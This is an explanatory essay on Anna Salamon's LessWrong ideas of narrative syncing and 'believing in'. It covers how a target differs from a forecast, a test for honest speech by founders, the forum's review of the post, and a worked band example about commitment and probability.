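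The test also doesn't separate harmful from harmless syncing. Children pretending that sand is lava discourage each other from doubting it, just as employees discourage each other from doubting the plan. But no child has a sincere opinion about whether the sand is lava, so the group loses no information when the doubter stops talking.

### Go clubs, experts and the correction of errors

The commenter Taran thought that confusion between syncing and information was uncommon and not very interesting, because the two usually overlap. Suppose someone asks the members of a go club how to get better at the board game. Following their advice would make him a stronger player and also more like a typical club member. Someone who only wanted to fit in would ask most of the same questions, so the members would struggle to tell him from someone who wanted to improve, and might have no reason to try.

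Salamon agreed that this was true of most go clubs, but said two features make them unusual. Players constantly win and lose fair games, so they get fast, trustworthy feedback on whether the advice works. They also play as individuals and don't need to organise anyone else to win. She imagined a club that exaggerated the value of a famous player's practice problems so that he would stay and the members could boast about him. She expected what helps members fit in to differ more often from what helps them improve in groups with an ideology, such as a church or a campaigning organisation, and, less confidently, in companies that follow one person's vision.

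Her reply only partly answers Taran's objection. It gives a good reason to expect more trouble in fields such as AI safety, where people wait years to learn whether they were right. But it concerns where disguised syncing could survive and doesn't address Taran's doubt about how often it happens.

AllAmericanBreakfast objected instead that when an uninformed person disagrees with an expert, the expert may have good reasons to press him to give in. Mild humiliation might push him to do some research. Teaching him on the spot might waste everyone's time. The dissenter might have found a real but manageable problem that the group should deal with later, or he might be presenting a difference in values as a disagreement about facts. AllAmericanBreakfast thought these motives were common, but added that sometimes the leaders are wrong.

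That last point is serious because the person under pressure often can't tell whether the expert is right. An irritated tone sounds much the same from someone who has studied the question for ten years as from someone who has never checked. Most of these reasons would also still work if stated openly. An expert can say that a problem is real but can wait, or that the disagreement is about values, and the listener then learns something true.

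Salamon asked whether people who want good group reasoning should try to minimise disguised syncing. Her tentative answer was yes, though she said that nobody had checked it enough. One commenter guessed that minimising narrative syncing mattered less than staying open to correction. In their view, people always take a great deal of syncing for granted, and a group's ability to fix its mistakes decides whether it moves towards the truth or towards delusion. The commenter wanted groups to keep all of this ability, because small failures to correct an error can turn into a shared habit of not thinking about the subject, but was less sure how to do this without losing momentum.

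These two positions are closer than they look. Salamon edited her question to clarify that she meant disguised syncing, and the kind she most objected to is harmful largely because it prevents correction. The commenter's proposal also fits another reader's point that groups sometimes need commands. Someone who shouts "Take cover!" shouldn't stop for a discussion, but people can ask afterwards whether there was any danger.

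### Ways to coordinate more openly

Salamon suggested that when a newcomer questions a premise, the others can say that his doubt makes sense and openly ask him to assume the premise for now, so that they can finish that part of the discussion. The group keeps its momentum, and he doesn't have to pretend to be convinced.

Taran doubted that there was much of a problem, but suggested reducing it by separating "here's what we do" from "here's why". Members of the go club could say that they all studied beginners' problems about keeping groups of stones alive before reading a book of tactics. They could then explain that each tactic might come up once a game at most, while the survival of stones matters on every move. The newcomer learns the custom and also gets a reason he can test by playing.

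Another commenter recommended asking "What am I missing?" instead of "Am I missing anything?", which the commenter tended to ask when hoping for confirmation and a quick start on a plan. People can easily answer "no" to "Am I missing anything?", but "What am I missing?" implies that there is something to find, so mentioning it is less awkward.

Salamon preferred to respond to disguised syncing by looking into it with curiosity, together with the other person, or by sidestepping it. She did not want people to tell others to stop, because most people who do it don't think they are doing anything harmful, and she wasn't certain enough of her own concepts to accuse anyone. One reader found that the concept made such speech easier to tolerate. This reader was slightly upset when people announced that "the norm is" to put away all the pieces of a new toy, but recognising this as narrative syncing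 made it easier to see that the announcement was useful.

No one in the discussion reports trying Salamon's suggested request on a newcomer. Its value also depends on whether the group later returns to the premise. If the group never does, the "for now" in the request becomes permanent, and the newcomer's question goes unanswered, just as it would have if the group had pressed him to agree.

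## Salamon's revision: believing in a project without predicting its success

At the end of *Narrative Syncing*, Salamon was still confused about self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a host tells her guests, "Everyone is going to dance tonight." She may expect them to, which makes it a forecast. But she also hopes that saying it will get them dancing, and Salamon's definition of information sharing excludes sentences that the speaker intends to make accurate by saying them.

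If each guest will dance only when he expects the others to, then a prediction that everyone will dance or that everyone will sit will come true if all the guests believe it. The host therefore can't decide what to say by asking which prediction is accurate. One of Salamon's commenters noticed the same thing about a single person's plans. Someone who predicts that he won't do something may not do it, but if he were certain that he would, he might go ahead, and either prediction would turn out to be right. He needs some other reason to choose between them, such as preferring one of the outcomes.

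Salamon took up cases like these in *Believing In*, which she posted on LessWrong on 8 February 2024. She later wrote that people had recognised self-fulfilling beliefs in older discussions on the forum, but that she had thought such beliefs were an uninteresting exception. She now thought they were central to how people organise anything complicated, alone or together.

### Bets and pledges

In an early CFAR test session, Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She planned to ask how the world would look if each belief were true, and how it would look if it were false. They wrote things like "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people", which can't be true or false. At the time she concluded that they didn't know beliefs were supposed to be predictions. By 2024 she thought they had been naming something different from predictions and equally legitimate.

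Salamon compares an ordinary belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, such as whether it will snow tomorrow. She compares believing in something to a pledge on Kickstarter, a website where a project collects its backers' money only if pledges reach a target, because the pledge helps bring about what the backer wants. So when a baker says "I believe in this bakery", Salamon takes her to mean that she is putting effort into it and expects more effort, from her or others, to have good results. "I believe in you" means roughly that the speaker will help where she easily can, and will stake some of her reputation on others being glad they helped too. Salamon was least sure that her model fits "I believe in atoms" and "I believe in God".

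A good reason to commit to a project can be a bad reason to predict its success. Wanting a bakery is an excellent reason to help build one, but wanting snow doesn't make it more likely. People also give forecasts a probability, whereas they describe commitments by their strength. Salamon imagines Bob, who will keep his new bakery going through considerable hardship but won't be very surprised if it fails. He is the sort of person Yudkowsky was looking for in "On Doing the Improbable", because he perseveres without inflating his odds.

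Evidence still matters to Bob. If his plan assumes 200 customers a day, he should be able to picture how the shop would serve 200 people before they get tired of queuing. He can also learn that he backed the wrong thing, like the many people who gave up on Marxism partly because of Stalin.

Salamon also sketched what she called a toy model of how a group might choose among projects. People publicly commit some of their effort to a project, and it goes ahead once enough people have committed. People who backed a project that others end up liking gain reputation, and their next commitment carries more weight. Her example is Martin Luther King, who committed himself to civil rights when the cause had much less support and later received enormous credit for it. In this model, a person who says "I believe in this" is asking others to spend time considering the project, and will lose standing if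 it wastes their energy.

### The three-hour email

Salamon's most detailed example is writing a difficult email, which involves many small decisions about quality and speed, such as how long to look for a word and whether to rewrite a paragraph. If she adopts the target "I'll get this done in about three hours", she can make these decisions consistently. Without a target, she might spend several minutes on an unimportant sentence and then rush the important ones.

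She actually expects the job to take longer than three hours, and in one passage she puts it at ten. Three hours is the time for a typical run, in which the printer works, nobody phones with anything urgent, and she doesn't discover halfway through that she is confused about her main point. Because many things could slow the job down and almost nothing could speed it up, the average time is well above the typical one.

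Suppose, to add an invented detail, that the email has twelve paragraphs. With a three-hour target, she has 15 minutes for each. Dividing her ten-hour forecast instead would give her 50 minutes for each, which is far too much, because most of the extra seven hours are for interruptions and confusions that may never happen. She should use the target to pace her writing and give the forecast to a colleague who is waiting for the email.

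Salamon acknowledged that she already knew about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their tasks will take, so her account explains this finding after the fact. Her account also doesn't show that every underestimate is a useful target, since some people are just wrong about how long things take.

She generalised from the email to projects that nobody can yet picture accurately, such as a friendship or an essay whose ideas aren't finished. Believing in such a project means choosing to act for a while as though building it, and expecting good results from doing so, even if they differ from the original picture. This is different from predicting that the project will work.

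This requires a person to keep two numbers in mind without letting one change the other. Salamon found this hard at first because missing a target hurt her pride. She says she learned to do it partly through about 20 hours of difficult games, in which she practised trying her hardest to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. Two other people described learning something similar in a Twitter thread she linked to. She saw no reason in principle why teams couldn't do it too, but she reported no cases and asked readers about their experience.

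### A test for a founder's speech

Trouble is likely to start in teams, because one person can mistake another's target for a forecast. Salamon considered the chief executive of a small business who wants investment and hard work from others. He has an incentive to exaggerate the company's prospects, which harms anyone who relies on him. He also has a good reason to choose a picture of how the business could succeed, work from it himself, and describe it clearly enough for the staff to join in. Salamon wanted people to discourage the exaggeration but allow him to use the picture in these ways, provided that it is worth the investment.

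Salamon distinguishes believing in a project from deception by asking whether the speaker's statements would still have their intended effect if listeners could see how he had produced them. They should still work if he believes in the project, but not if he is deceiving people.

A founder might privately give her company a 20% chance of success but tell a recruit, "We'll be in every hospital within five years." If she is counting on him to think this likely, her speech fails the test, because he would lose interest if he knew her real estimate. But she may be counting on him to like the plan, think the goal worth a 20% chance, and want to know that she won't give up. In that case, he could know all of this and still join.

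A founder can also fail the test without lying. Suppose she has talked herself into believing that the chance of success is 90%, because confidence helps her raise money. A recruit who could see how she had reached that figure would stop relying on it. Salamon thought self-deception might be the easiest way for a chief executive to deceive others, and that it could also damage the executive's own judgment.

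Listeners can't apply the test directly because nobody can inspect a founder's reasoning. A founder can approximate it by stating her odds of success alongside her plan and seeing whether people still want to join. This would make things easier for the chief executives who had told Salamon about the pressure to "believe" a start-up plan, though they might lose some investors.

Salamon guessed that people in her circles lacked this distinction and so made two opposite mistakes. The first was judging honest leaders too harshly when their commitment sounded like overconfidence. The second was becoming more tolerant of deception in general, because they sensed that a rule such as "never sound more hopeful about your start-up than a reasonable outsider would" forbade something valuable but couldn't say what.

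### The "earnest inside"

On the day she published the new post, Salamon added a comment under the old one. She now thought that "narrative syncing" described the outside of a common pattern but missed the "earnest inside" that the pattern is designed around. Seen from outside, the office worker who says "we don't shout around here" is getting her colleagues to talk and act alike, but she may also be keeping her own voice down because she thinks a quiet office is worth the effort, and inviting them to do the same.

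In Salamon's example, a member who decides that "this newcomer is welcome", and visibly vouches for him, helps to make it true. She believed she had seen some LessWrong users stand by to see whether a conversation or a friendship would go well, because they didn't want to pretend something was so when it wasn't. She thought they missed a lot of good things by distrusting this kind of speech.

Salamon still thought that some syncing was insincere, and that people often keep using words that have lost their original meaning, for instance to manipulate others. A company might go on saying "we believe in quality" after dismissing its inspectors. She still wanted a name for this that would stand to "believing in" as lying stands to ordinary belief. "Narrative syncing" didn't quite fit, and she said she didn't often think in terms of it.

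The missing word would cover insincere speakers, but not everything that worried Salamon in 2022, because earnest speakers can also mislead. If Bob says "this bakery is going to work" and means that he is committed to it, his landlord may still take this as a forecast. Bob's staff may also find it harder to voice doubts to someone who cares so much. The 2022 idea of disguised narrative syncing is therefore still useful for describing listeners' mistakes, whether or not the speaker is sincere.

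### An ordinary belief plus a commitment

One reviewer thought that "believing in" something is just an ordinary belief that investing in it will have good results, plus a public declaration of support. This is close to Salamon's own definition and explains the bakery example well. The reviewer saw the three-hour email as plain motivated thinking, possibly half-knowing self-deception in which people distort their real beliefs to get the work done.

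Salamon had described a third ingredient in an earlier comment. She wrote that a person who believes in something bases part of her effort on a set of premises that usually differ from what she really thinks. Collaborators can also share premises that don't match their individual beliefs, for example about whether their project needs money more than new ideas. In the email example, the writer can use the three-hour picture to decide how long to spend on a sentence, which she couldn't do with only the belief that targets help or a public promise to finish. Whether this is self-deception depends on whether she still gives her honest forecast when asked.

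Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of belief can be separated so neatly. Salamon had used a scene from the animated series *Avatar* in which Katara expresses her belief in the hero, Aang. The commenter took Katara's statement as both a prediction that Aang can save the world and an invitation to help him. The prediction is a reason to accept the invitation, and accepting it makes the prediction more likely to come true. Salamon's model allows for this loop, but a listener then can't treat the sentence as only a pledge.

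Other readers disliked the phrase "believing in". One traced it to Christian creeds, which combine the claim that God exists with devotion to him, and proposed "support", "trust", "love" or "hold dear" instead. A commenter whose native language has the same phrase said that "I believe in you" feels more like "I would bet on you" and doesn't imply an offer of help. This is evidence against Salamon's claim that nearly everyone means the same thing by "believing in".

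"Support" would certainly be clearer for a political party. It works less well for the email, since people don't normally talk about supporting finishing by dinner. "Target", the word Salamon used to use, seems better there than "support" or "believe in". Salamon defended her choice by arguing that ordinary phrases that have lasted for generations often correspond to useful ideas. She conceded that this defence depends partly on whether her model matches what English speakers usually mean.

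Salamon was answering a reviewer who had at first found the post dangerous, fearing that the idea would spread faster than its usefulness warranted and disrupt a community in which people thought for themselves and shared what they saw. Salamon admitted that two of her choices had helped it spread: she had used a common phrase, and one that conflicted with "belief", one of the forum's most basic concepts. Almost two years later, the reviewer used the idea often and found it helpful. For instance, if a friend says he is taking up exercise, the reviewer might invite him for a run without being convinced that he will keep it up. The reviewer still somewhat regretted that the idea now divided up a subtle subject in one particular way.

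### The forum's verdict

These assessments come from LessWrong's annual review, in which members review older posts and vote on which have lasted. Ben Pace nominated the post with a score of +9. He wrote that it had possibly influenced him more than any other LessWrong post of 2024, and that it had helped him notice things he believed in but hadn't let himself acknowledge. The reviewer who had feared its spread gave it +4, and the one who proposed the reduction expected to give it between 1 and 4. Salamon reviewed it herself and still agreed with basically everything in it, though she suspected it could be put more clearly.

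According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, 363 people voted, and the top 50 posts entered the forum's permanent collection. LessWrong lists "Believing In" second among these, after an essay by Joe Carlsmith, who won the review. The vote shows that many of the forum's active members valued the idea, but not whether they now separate their commitments from their forecasts any better than before.

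### "I believe that we will win"

A December 2025 post, "Little Echo", contrasts a commitment with a forecast. The writer attended that year's Secular Solstice in Berkeley, a gathering where people from this community sing and reflect. Its theme was "I don't think we're going to make it". The writer and Raymond Arnold, who ran the event, both think that sufficiently advanced AI is probably coming and that humanity probably won't survive it, although the outcome could still go either way. Yet during the event the writer kept hearing another sentence, "I believe that we will win", from an advertisement for the United States men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win.

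A commenter referred readers to Salamon's post and also quoted Yudkowsky's maxim, "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." The commenter thought Salamon was right that people use the word "belief" for two things, but that the community had not yet worked out how the second use fits into its idea of good reasoning.

"Little Echo" passes Salamon's test, because the writer states the grim forecast outright and nobody who reads the whole post could mistake the slogan for a prediction, though someone who saw only the slogan might. It's less clear that the slogan is a full example of "believing in". The writer invests in the cause, and describes giving up most of life's pleasures almost every day to work on it. But Salamon's email writer acts on her target, while this writer says that by default humanity loses, and "I act accordingly". The writer seems to work from the forecast,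 and may use the slogan only to keep their spirits up.

### Holding a band together

A commenter under "Little Echo" wondered whether confusing the two kinds of belief might sometimes be useful. In the commenter's example, some friends are thinking of starting a band. Each privately thinks it has a 70% chance of success if everyone stays and almost none if anyone leaves, and each would need a 50% chance to make the effort worthwhile. But their estimates fluctuate, and someone's will probably fall below 50% eventually, so a member who expects this has no reason to start.

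The commenter didn't say how likely anyone was to leave. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the band has four members and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving:

chance of success = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

At 46%, the band isn't worth starting, although every member thinks it would be if they all stayed. A member who is sure she will stay has only the other three to worry about, but that raises her estimate to just 51%, barely above the 50% needed. If something cut each person's chance of leaving to 5%, the band's chance would rise to 57%. Even a cut to 8% would bring it to about 50%.

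The commenter suggested that professed certainty could do this. If all four say "I'm certain we'll succeed", anyone who later leaves has to admit to having been wrong, which is embarrassing. Each knows the others face the same embarrassment, so each can trust them a little more. This can work even if they all strongly suspect one another of exaggerating, because leaving would still be embarrassing.

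Between the members, "I'm certain" may pass Salamon's test, since they know not to take it literally and it still holds them together. It fails the test with outsiders. A cousin who takes the members at their word and lends the band $10,000, which it can repay only if it succeeds, expects all of it back. With a 57% chance of success, she would get back $5,700 on average. The commenter also worried that such talk could mislead people about the music industry. If many bands talk this way, each gains some trust among its members, but everyone else finds it harder to learn how often bands succeed.

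The commenter pointed out that the members can lose too, since all four might come to think the band isn't worth the effort but keep quiet because each believes that saying so would betray the others. The commenter also admitted to being uncomfortable with inaccurate statements made for social reasons, and so perhaps biased against them.

An open commitment would avoid much of this. Each member could say, "I give us 70% if we all stay, and I'll stay for a year if the rest of you will." Someone else in the discussion mentioned assurance contracts, agreements that, like Kickstarter pledges, bind people only if enough others join. The first commenter doubted that announcing a plan to act against one's later incentives would convince anyone. But a promise also puts a member's reputation at stake, and more directly, because leaving would break it whether or not her estimate had changed. The cousin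 would hear the real odds, and members could discuss their doubts without seeming to be leaving.

A promise could still be weaker, because someone who says "70%" has already given herself an excuse for losing heart. If that raised each member's chance of leaving from 5% to 9%, the band's chances would fall back below 50%. No one in the discussion had evidence on whether people keep honest promises less faithfully than they live up to exaggerated claims. But the one-year limit has an advantage, because it gives the four a date on which any of them can say that the band isn't working.
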